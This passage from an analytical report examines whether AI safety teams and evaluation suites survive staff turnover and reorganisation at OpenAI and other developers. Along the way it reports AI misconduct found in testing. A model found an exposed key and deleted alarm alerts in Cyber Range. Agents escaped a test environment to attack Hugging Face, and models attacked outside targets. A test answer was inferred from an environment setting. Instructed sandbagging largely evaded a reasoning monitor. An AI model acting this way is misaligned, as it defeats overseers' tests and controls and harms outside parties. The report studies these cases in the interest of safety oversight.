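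A project that began under Brundage and passed to Achiam has therefore lost its team twice, along with both of its senior sponsors. Another team could still be running it. But each transfer is a handover like the one from Ines to Tomas, made harder because the receiving team has its own priorities and may never have wanted the project. Outsiders cannot check whether the project continues, because advice to executives leaves few public traces even when the work is going well.

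### Preparedness and the reorganisation of July 2026

The Preparedness team is the closest of these teams to Ines's work. It tested whether OpenAI's models could contribute to catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos de su inteligencia* (2026) lists the team's subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that can copy or adapt themselves. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, but Obsolete dates it to that December, when the company published its Preparedness Framework.

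The first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. Candela left the post in the spring of 2025 and wrote on LinkedIn some weeks later that he had become an intern on a healthcare team.

A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair changes every year, handled all the governance. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000. Dylan Scandinaro got the job in February 2026, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026).

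Mądry and Candela each led the team for less than a year, and about ten months passed between Candela's tenure and Scandinaro's. But testing continued under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose responsibilities included the preparedness evaluations. None of the three heads left OpenAI when he gave up the post, which may have helped, because a successor could have asked them about old thresholds.

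Heidecke's own departure became public on 10 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke had joined in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

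In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Constantin (2026) first covered the Financial Times story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment. The article was later updated to acknowledge that this was a mistake and to note that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

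The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both say that senior people are each responsible for a subject, and the spokesperson said they all work under Jain. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed and now works on the risks of AI that improves itself, so he may be one of the subject leads, though the spokesperson did not name the leads.

They dispute whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. The spokesperson named no head of Preparedness below Jain, and nobody has publicly discussed a separate budget. From outside, Preparedness therefore looks more like a shared name for three groups than a single team, but a published organisation chart could show otherwise.

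It is also unclear how much changed in July. The arrangement sounds a lot like the one OpenAI described in the spring of 2025, when it said several teams shared the work. Either the company combined the work under Scandinaro and divided it again within six months, or it had never combined the work and the reported break-up mostly eliminated a job title.

### The resignation and dismissals of October 2026

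According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), David Robinson once led the transparency work of OpenAI's safety team, overseeing the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture "broken".

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* gives the fullest account of Robinson's argument. OpenAI releases systems, watches what goes wrong and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" that will become intolerable as the systems grow more capable. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.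 OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

Robinson said the company published a safety report for launch after launch and still took too little care. He did not claim that the reports had stopped or that his successors would drop them. If he is right, the practice he ran continued but had too little effect on the pace of the work around it, much like the established ethics practices that interviewees described to Ahlawat and colleagues. He is one witness, and he was leaving, but he had seen the process at 12 launches, so his complaint carries more weight than an outsider's would.

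Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals came amid a dispute about how far people will be able to follow AI models' reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which staff can check for signs of misbehaviour. Newer designs might do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

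Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the readable steps. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni spent the summer of 2026 promoting a proposal that companies agree not to build models that hide those steps. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR was investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

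In September, an article in The Information described the design of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the phones contained self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR with its investigation. OpenAI fired all three researchers about a week later.

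OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and said it does not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason.

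The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning about monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints a post in which he said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

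OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Balesni seems unsure too. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him hopes it was only a bad investigation, carried out by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer. OpenAI had made similar dismissals in April 2024, when it fired two researchers over alleged leaks. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on that team. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports Aschenbrenner's reply that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

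The dismissals probably did most damage to the contact with outside investigators, because so much of it depended on Korbak personally. A replacement would need to know whom to call at METR, what to tell them and which channel to use. OpenAI and Korbak disagree about what the rules were on the last two points. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes and discusses an open letter in which the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would help a successor whichever side is right about the firings. It might also reassure colleagues who, according to Korbak, are now afraid to talk to outsiders at all.

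OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers about preserving the research on monitoring, and pointed to its publications, a set of public tests, and the system card for Astra. All of these date from before the dismissals or within weeks of them, so they show that the company had a research programme, but not yet that the programme has survived. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the terms but thought they fell well short of what Altman had promised in September.

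### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Google had just put its responsible AI work under a vice-president, Marian Croak. The team continued within Croak's larger organisation, though several members left, some for a research institute that Gebru founded.

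One of that team's practices has lasted and spread. In 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Google still publishes model cards, and so do many other developers, most of whose staff never worked with Mitchell or Gebru. In Tolbert and Zucker's terms, the model card no longer depended on its champions because it had spread to many organisations. The quality of the cards is less secure. In 2025, critics complained that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model and that the card contained little detail.

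Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. According to a March 2023 report in Platformer, the team once had about 30 members, a reorganisation cut it to seven in October 2022, and Microsoft later laid off the rest during much wider job cuts. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said that it had added people in its product teams. A former member of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that product staff often couldn't see how the principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them. The written rules survived, but it is much less clear who took over explaining them to product staff.

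Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Axios notes that Google and Meta have dispersed safety and responsibility staff in reorganisations, and that the companies defended this in much the same words as OpenAI.

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. His team had helped develop constitutional classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with weapons. Anthropic had been using them in its products since May 2025. Other people can maintain filters that are already in use, so his departure was much less of a risk to them than it would have been to an unfinished research project.

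| Team | Mandate | What happened to the leader | What happened to the unit and its people | Where the tasks went | Output traceable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI (July 2023 to May 2024) | Controlling systems much cleverer than people | Sutskever and Leike left | Dissolved; many researchers left | Wider research, at first under Schulman | Research on monitoring models' reasoning |
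| AGI Readiness, OpenAI (to October 2024) | Advice on preparing for AGI | Brundage left | Closed; members reassigned | Chief economist, Mission Alignment, other teams | Economic research; little else visible |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI (September 2024 to February 2026) | Explaining the company's mission | Achiam changed jobs, then left | Disbanded; six or seven people reassigned | Other teams | Little visible |
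| Preparedness, OpenAI (from October 2023) | Testing for catastrophic risks | Three heads in turn moved to other work inside OpenAI | Disbanded in July 2026 according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Subject leads under Jain | System card for GPT-6 Astra |
| Ethical AI, Google | Social harms of AI | Gebru and Mitchell left or were fired, 2020 to 2021 | Continued in a larger group; several members left | Same group, under Croak | Model cards |
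| Ethics and Society, Microsoft (to March 2023) | Applying principles to products | No separate departure; the whole team went | Cut to seven people, then laid off | Office of Responsible AI and product teams | Company rules, mostly the work of others |
| Responsible AI, Meta (to November 2023) | Reducing harm from Meta's AI | No departure at the time of the split | Split; most moved to generative AI | Product and infrastructure teams | Little visible |
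| Safeguards research, Anthropic | Defences against misuse | Sharma left in February 2026 | Unclear from outside | Unclear from outside | Constitutional classifiers, already in use |

A leader's departure is a poor predictor of what happens to the team. Google's team lost both leaders and continued. Preparedness changed heads twice and was reportedly broken up while its third head was still at the company. Microsoft eliminated its team in a round of layoffs. Only Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended at about the same time as their leaders left.

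The type of output is a better guide to what lasted. Model cards and classifiers lasted, or were at least well placed to last, because other people were already using them when their creators left. The economists kept publishing under a new senior leader. Advice, long-range plans and a reserved share of computing power are the hardest to trace, and they depended more on somebody senior continuing to ask for them.

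### Does integration spread safety work or lose the whole picture?

When a company breaks up a safety team, it usually argues that safety work belongs throughout the organisation and that a separate team gets ignored. Critics reply that only a dedicated team can secure resources and a role in decisions. Constantin objects more specifically that no single team now has a complete view of the work Preparedness covered.

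Ines's water plant best illustrates that objection. Suppose a new model can break into a plant's network, but only with some help from the attacker. It also gives fairly good advice about dosing chemicals and sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The leads for cybersecurity, chemicals and self-improvement each test their own part, and each result falls just below the threshold. But an attacker would use all three abilities together. If nobody is responsible for testing the combination, the leads can approve a dangerous model even when each of them has been careful.

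The critics' argument about resources is weakened by the fact that a separate team does not guarantee them. Superalignment was a separate team with two famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, and by Leike's account it still couldn't get enough. Having a separate team did make the shortage visible, because outsiders could compare the promised share with what the team said it had received. When the work is spread across the company, there is no such figure, and a cut of the same size could go unnoticed by outsiders.

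OpenAI's hiring is some evidence for the whole-picture view. In 2025 the company told Obsolete that several teams shared the work, but before the end of the year it was looking for one person to lead it. When Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment, he wrote that they would need to make changes "across our entire company", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Evidently someone senior thought the work needed a coordinator. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and public criticism from former staff at the time, and a prominent appointment would help it respond to both.

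The job of considering all the risks together may have moved from a team to a manager and a committee, rather than disappeared. Jain oversees all three subject leads, and the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to look at the risks as a whole. Whether that is good enough depends on whether either of them can order a test that no subject lead has proposed, and has the staff to run it.

The attack on Hugging Face does not help to settle the matter. Some coverage linked it to the end of Preparedness, but it happened weeks before the reported break-up, when the older arrangement was still in place and Scandinaro was in his post.

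Better evidence would have to come from inside the company, and most of it would not be hard to collect:

- **Combined tests.** If integration works, somebody still tests combinations like the one at the water plant, and a named person signs an overall judgement. If the whole picture has gone, the release file will contain three separate chapters and a summary that nobody had the authority to change.
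- **Who finds the faults.** Integration should mean that product and training staff catch more of the serious faults before release. If the critics are right, more faults will turn up after release, particularly ones that fall between two leads' subjects.
- **Total effort.** Adding up the staff hours and computing power that all teams spend on safety, before and after the change, would show whether the work spread out or shrank. Counting the people with "safety" in their job title would not, because integration is supposed to reduce that number.
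- **Disagreements.** Under either arrangement, somebody should occasionally ask for a delay and get one. If the requests stop after a merger, the models may have become safer, or the person who used to ask may now report to the person who wants to launch.

The last of these matters especially at OpenAI, where one vice-president is now responsible for both research and safety. She can resolve conflicts between the two quickly, and perhaps well, but fewer people will learn about them.

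A company that dissolves a safety team is not necessarily singling out safety. In November 2026, OpenAI also broke up its robotics team and moved the staff into its research and product groups. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* attributes this partly to Altman's wish to drop "side quests" before the share sale. OpenAI said the work would go better inside the main organisation, much the same reason it had given for dissolving Superalignment. It had closed an earlier robotics programme in 2020 and started again in 2024. OpenAI could pause robotics for four years because it sold no robots in the meantime, but a developer that paused safety testing for that long would release several generations of models without the tests.

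All of these cases come from a record that overrepresents bad news. Reporters cover team closures and resignation letters, but not safety tests that continue to run as usual. People who leave angry publish essays, while those who stay are often not free to. The table is therefore heavily weighted towards teams that ended badly, and it should not be used to estimate a survival rate.

The press also misses some disruptions. OpenAI announced neither Mądry's move nor Candela's, and outsiders learned of Candela's only because he posted about it. A lack of news about a team is therefore weak evidence that nothing has disrupted it. Researchers could get a fairer sample by listing every safety team that developers named in their system cards and blog posts in, say, 2023, and checking what each was doing three years later.

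## Whether evaluation suites and red-teaming routines keep running

Outsiders rarely learn who runs a particular test at an AI developer, but system cards list many tests by name, so outsiders can follow a test from one model to the next even as staff change. Some of the same tests kept appearing in OpenAI's system cards while the leadership of its Preparedness work changed several times.

### The parts of a test

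To run the water-plant test on a sixth model, Tomas needs the test's code, a working environment (the software in which the model acts, such as a simulated plant network), scoring rules, a threshold, computing time, an owner and a place in the release schedule. Any of these can fail after Ines leaves, and most failures leave some trace.

| Part | How it fails after the author leaves | How the failure shows |
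|---|---|---|
| Code | It relies on a program or an account that only Ines kept up to date | The run crashes, or the number of questions shrinks |
| Working environment | It no longer suits the new model, or it has a hole that nobody knows about | Scores jump or collapse on a few tasks; the model succeeds by a route nobody planned |
| Scoring rules | Newcomers settle unclear cases differently | Old answers get different marks when somebody scores them again |
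| Threshold | The number stays but the reason for it is lost | Different documents explain the same number differently |
| Computing time | It came out of her project's budget | Fewer attempts at each question |
| Owner | Everyone assumes that a colleague is looking after the test | Faults stay unrepaired, and nobody can explain an odd result |
| Place in the release schedule | The launch date moves and the test does not | Results describe an earlier version of the model, or arrive after the decision |

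A crash is the easiest of these to deal with, because somebody has to do something about it. But leaving out the part that crashes creates a new problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February for a model that specialises in programming, has a small example. Testers ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public test of breaking into web applications, because they had trouble moving it onto the company's systems. The model scored 90 percent. Depending on how it did on the six missing tasks, it could have scored from about 77 to 92 percent on the full test. OpenAI disclosed the gap, so readers can allow for it. But a successor who copied the setup without the explanation would be running 34 tasks under the name of a 40-task test.

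A fault in the environment can be harder to notice, because the test still produces a score. OpenAI's Cyber Range puts a model into simulated computer networks and gives it an attacker's objective. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log that the test's builders had left exposed, used the key to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. In another, it was supposed to break faulty encryption but took a password from the same logging service instead. When OpenAI repaired the fault and reran both scenarios, the model failed the first and solved the second as intended. An automatic pass-or-fail check would have recorded the original runs as two successes, so somebody had to read what the model did and know what it was supposed to do.

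Even a carefully written record can leave questions that only the test's owner can answer. The results table in the February card shows GPT-5.2-Codex as the only model to pass a scenario called Leaked Token, but the text names an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The overall pass rates agree with the table. Staff had found an unintended weakness in the scenario while testing GPT-5.2-Codex, so the single pass may not have meant much. The person who ran the test could presumably resolve the discrepancy quickly.

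Thresholds can lose their explanation in the same way. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and 19 scientists took it to give OpenAI a human score for comparison. The February card describes 54 percent as the "consensus expert baseline". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a virology test, 22.1 percent is the median expert score in the February card and the mean in the September card. The two statistics could be equal in each case, but it looks as if somebody relabelled the numbers.

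Neither label changes the verdict on Astra, which scored well above the virology threshold and below the ProtocolQA one. But if Tomas had to set an equivalent threshold for a harder version of ProtocolQA, he would need to know whether the old threshold represented the experts' combined answer or one unusually good expert. The cards describe it both ways.

Time pressure affects tests that involve people more than it affects automated ones. Before releasing o3-mini in January 2025, OpenAI did its red teaming and two persuasion tests with people on a nearly finished version of the model. It ran all its other tests on the final version and judged that the earlier results still held. That may well have been right, but it took someone competent to make the judgement. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could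 read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo considered the low rates of bad behaviour weak evidence because the testing period was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made a set of alignment tests a condition for using new models inside the company, before any decision to sell them. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. A test that holds up the company's own engineers is unlikely to lapse unnoticed, though some of them will resent it.

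### Which of OpenAI's tests lasted

The following table traces some named tests through OpenAI's cards for o1 (December 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI may still run a test that has disappeared from its cards.

| Test | o1 and GPT-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra | Reason OpenAI gave |
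|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Both | Reported | Reported | |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Both | Reported | Reported | |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Both | Reported | Reported; may retire | Possibly saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench (biology) | GPT-5 only | Reported | Reported; may retire | Possibly near saturation |
| Capture the flag (hacking puzzles) | Both | Hardest level only | Retired | Saturated |
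| CVE-Bench | Neither | Reported | Retired | Saturated |
| Cyber Range | GPT-5 only | Reported | Absent | None in the Astra card |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A (research faults) | GPT-5 only | Reported | Replaced | Some problems impossible under test conditions |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Both | Absent | Revised | Some tasks saturated or uninformative |
| Persuasion tests | o1 only | Absent | Absent | Category dropped from the company's framework |

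Three biology tests have stayed in use through every change of leadership since 2024. They are sets of questions with known answers, so an engineer who has never met their authors can run them without rebuilding anything. Outside organisations also helped create all three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied the virology questions, and OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. That test is still in use, although Gryphon stopped being an independent firm when Deloitte bought its business in 2024.

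The tests have kept their names but changed a little. The virology set had 350 questions in February and 322 in September, and the score against which OpenAI compares models rose from 22.1 to 31 percent. To compare GPT-5.3-Codex with Astra, an outsider would need to know whether the 28 missing questions were unusually hard.

In September, OpenAI used none of the three cyber tests it had relied on in February. These tests had always taken more work to maintain than the others. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range in April 2025, rebuilt its capture-the-flag set that July, and added scenarios to Cyber Range for at least three later models. The table may show the same pattern as Weick and Gilfillan's experiment, in which complicated procedures disappeared within a few generations while easy ones lasted.

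But the models' progress is probably the main reason. On its January 2025 scorecard for o3-mini, OpenAI rated cyber risk as Low. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High, and seven months later Astra was the first to reach Critical, the top level. A hacking test that was still informative for Astra would have been far too hard for o3-mini.

The replacements may not last long either. One is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the old flaws during training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it had memorized from a later year. OpenAI therefore built its own version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, and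 will presumably need another before long. To keep its cyber testing going, the company needs people who can keep building tests, and that skill is much harder to hand over than the existing tests.

The persuasion tests ended for a different reason, a change in OpenAI's written framework. In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini's persuasion risk as Medium, the same as for weapons and model autonomy and higher than for cybersecurity. In April it adopted a new version of its Preparedness Framework that tracked only three categories, none of them persuasion, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and other rules. No test had broken down, and the staff who knew how to run the tests may all have still been there, but removing a category from a framework can stop several tests at once, as effectively as losing the staff.

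### Telling retirement from neglect

A developer that retires a test properly records who checked it, what was wrong with it and what replaced it. By that standard, OpenAI handled its biological design tests well. It had three tests of whether a model could help an expert create a new pathogen. In the September card, OpenAI kept one, retired two and added three, and it reported the retired tests one last time to explain their faults.

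In one of the retired tests, the model was given five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the testers did not tell the model this. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0.0 percent, as did a version trained to be helpful without refusing. If picking the right protein was enough to pass, random guessing would have scored 20 percent. A zero from such a capable model therefore looks more like a problem with the test than a lack of biological knowledge, though OpenAI does not explain it.

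The other retired test scored the model's DNA designs using the predictions of existing software. OpenAI worried that a stronger model might learn to imitate that software's mistakes and score higher without getting better at biology. Three of the four tests now in use rely on unpublished laboratory measurements, and the fourth also compares predictions with measured results. OpenAI calls the new tests' thresholds preliminary and admits they were hard to set. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

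OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 real research problems that had each held up a major project at OpenAI for at least a day. In February, OpenAI used it as one of two tests to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for AI self-improvement. After the test had contributed to the release decision, the company found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. These problems kept every model's score down, which made models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were. The fault probably did not change the decision, since the other test also showed little progress.

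A test can also turn out to be faulty after it has passed a review. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen an existing set of programming problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. It later used them to measure model autonomy, one of its risk categories. In February 2026, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI told others to stop relying on the test as a measure of coding ability. The developers' names and instructions had presumably been kept, but the developers had missed faults that became visible only once models were good enough to write the correct solutions that the checks rejected.

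The withdrawn test SWE-bench Verified is among the sources OpenAI lists for CoT-Control, a collection of over 13,000 tasks for testing whether models can follow odd instructions about their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The company reports only the question-answering parts of CoT-Control in the September card. Flawed checks on the programming answers would matter little here anyway, because the test concerns the reasoning. But a withdrawn test can easily remain part of another, and a successor would need to know that it is there.

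HealthBench Consensus, part of a set of tests on the quality and safety of medical advice, is the clearest example of a saturated safety test that is still in the card. Five OpenAI models scored between 95.1 and 95.6, and Astra got the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that HealthBench as a whole is close to the point where differences are only noise, recommends a newer version, and reports the old ones "for completeness". This is a little like Ines's old test, whose score was always zero and still appeared in every card. However, a saturated test can still reveal a serious failure. If a training mistake made the next model give dangerous medical advice, the score would fall from 95 and somebody would notice. Keeping the test for that purpose is sensible as long as nobody cites it as evidence of progress.

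The test on tacit laboratory knowledge has a different problem, which is that OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in case the model is hiding what it knows. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63 percent. Counting its 16 refusals raises the score to 90 percent, which puts it above the 80 percent threshold. This is cautious, but the more often a model refuses, the less we learn from the test about what it could do if somebody got around the refusals.

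Some tests disappear without a stated reason. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, so later models could still score higher. In September, OpenAI explained why it had retired three other cyber tests but did not mention Cyber Range. A system card published between those dates may have addressed it, and Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, still covers similar long attacks.

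PersonQA, another example, measured how often models made false claims about people. Willison (2025) noted that the PersonQA section of the April 2025 card was getting a lot of attention. In that test, o3 made false claims about twice as often as the older o1. In the September 2026 card, OpenAI measures false claims using conversations in which users had reported an error. This may be a better test, since it uses real questions, but nobody can use it to tell whether the problem from 2025 has gone away.

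Outsiders cannot tell whether staff neglected a test or retired it for a good reason and forgot to mention it. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by listing every test from the previous system card with a line on what happened to it, as it already does for biological design.

Anthropic also reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated the company's cyber tests and most of its automated tests of AI research ability. To help decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought it could. Once tests stop being informative, the decision depends on the judgment of particular employees, who can leave.

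### What red teamers write down

Microsoft's red team, set up in 2018, is one of the longest-running in the field. Its members published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in January 2025 and have also released PyRIT, an open toolkit that grew out of scripts they began writing in 2022. PyRIT can send thousands of attacks, disguise them, score the replies and keep a record. A new employee or another company can use it without speaking to the people who wrote it.

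Microsoft's team said it could not automate some decisions. Testers still have to judge which harms are worth looking for in a given product, whether a reply would be harmful in a particular field or culture, and how a chatbot should respond to somebody in distress. The team also still had its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote the paper. Its seven years are therefore good evidence that a red team can last inside a large company, but weaker evidence that it can survive the loss of its founder.

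Tests that look automatic can also depend on human judgement. OpenAI sorted its capture-the-flag puzzles into high-school, college and professional levels based on the opinion of "our in-house cybersecurity expert", apparently one person. By February it reported only the professional level. If that expert left, the puzzles would still run, but nobody could be sure that a new puzzle labelled "professional" was as hard as the old ones.

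OpenAI has found a fairly good way to keep what its red teamers discover. In a 2024 paper on its external red-teaming programme, it described turning testers' findings into tests that it could run repeatedly. For Astra, OpenAI retried old jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), then varied them and searched for new ones. It found no significant return of the old problems. Each successful attack can become a permanent check that OpenAI can run without the person who thought of the attack.

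Four private red-teaming companies also tested Astra. They submit complete records of their attacks so that OpenAI's staff can reproduce them, but OpenAI also values experience that the records don't contain. It writes that working together over several launches has let the testers get to know its policies and refine their methods. If OpenAI changed suppliers, the new firm could read every old attack but would still need time to get as good at finding new ones. None of the four companies found a jailbreak serious enough to count. OpenAI's own searches did find some new jailbreaks, perhaps because its red teamers could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal safety rules.

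Outside testers can also provide continuity when the developer's own staff change. Irregular has tested OpenAI's models since at least April 2025, when it concluded that o3 and o4-mini posed no significant risk as tools for attackers. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, and in September Astra solved nine out of ten. Irregular owns this test, so OpenAI cannot accidentally delete it during a reorganisation. For the February report, Irregular also reran its other challenges on two older models, which makes the comparison much more trustworthy than one based on old records. But Irregular can test a model only if somebody at OpenAI grants it access and answers its questions, and the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR showed how fragile such cooperation can be.

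Anthropic's Frontier Red Team relied heavily on experts when it began, and in 2023 the company reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing what its models knew. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and later resumed them. The halt was deliberate and unrelated to staff or money, and it lasted a few weeks, which is too short for a team to forget much. Restarting would have been far riskier if the people who understood the test environments had left in the meantime, because a mistake in those environments had led to the break-ins.

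### Giving the work to models

OpenAI now uses other models, including one called GPT-Red, for much of its red-teaming. It estimates that part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. No human team could try that many attacks, and GPT-Red can keep running after staff leave. Other organisations can use such tools as well. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with a version of Petri, an automated auditing tool first developed at Anthropic. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it.

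Tests that use model-generated attacks have their own limitations. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra 97.3 percent. OpenAI points out that the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol, the older model, was bound to do badly. Astra had also trained against some of the attackers. To check whether it had merely learned their patterns, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in its training. This is a good precaution, but someone has to remember to keep such an attacker out of the next model's training.

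Models also increasingly mark the tests, which creates the same difficulty Tomas had with split decisions. To check whether Astra's behaviour depended on thoughts about being graded or watched, OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read its reasoning. When OpenAI replaces that marker, the new one may judge unclear cases differently. Small changes to a test can also visibly change its results. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety check in 5 percent of runs according to the original card, and in 7.3 percent under a slightly updated version of the test that OpenAI reported 19 days later. OpenAI disclosed the update and tested Astra again alongside the others, but a successor who had only the two numbers might think Sol had got worse.

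OpenAI can have every new marking model score a set of old answers before it takes over, as can be done with newcomers to the water-plant test. An AI marker has an advantage over Ines's two engineers because the company can store it and run it again years later.

Automated marking can also be more accurate than the method it replaces. SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find security flaws, came with a program to check their answers. OpenAI found that this program often could not tell whether a model had found the right flaw. OpenAI had an AI agent examine each solution more closely and suggested this improvement to the test's maintainer. If the maintainer adopts it, the improvement will no longer depend on OpenAI's staff.

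A deeper problem is that the model being tested may affect its own score. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then told Astra to hide what it was doing, and had another model check Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. This monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperforms of its own accord. But a test with working code, a committed owner and a firm place in the schedule could still give a falsely reassuring score.

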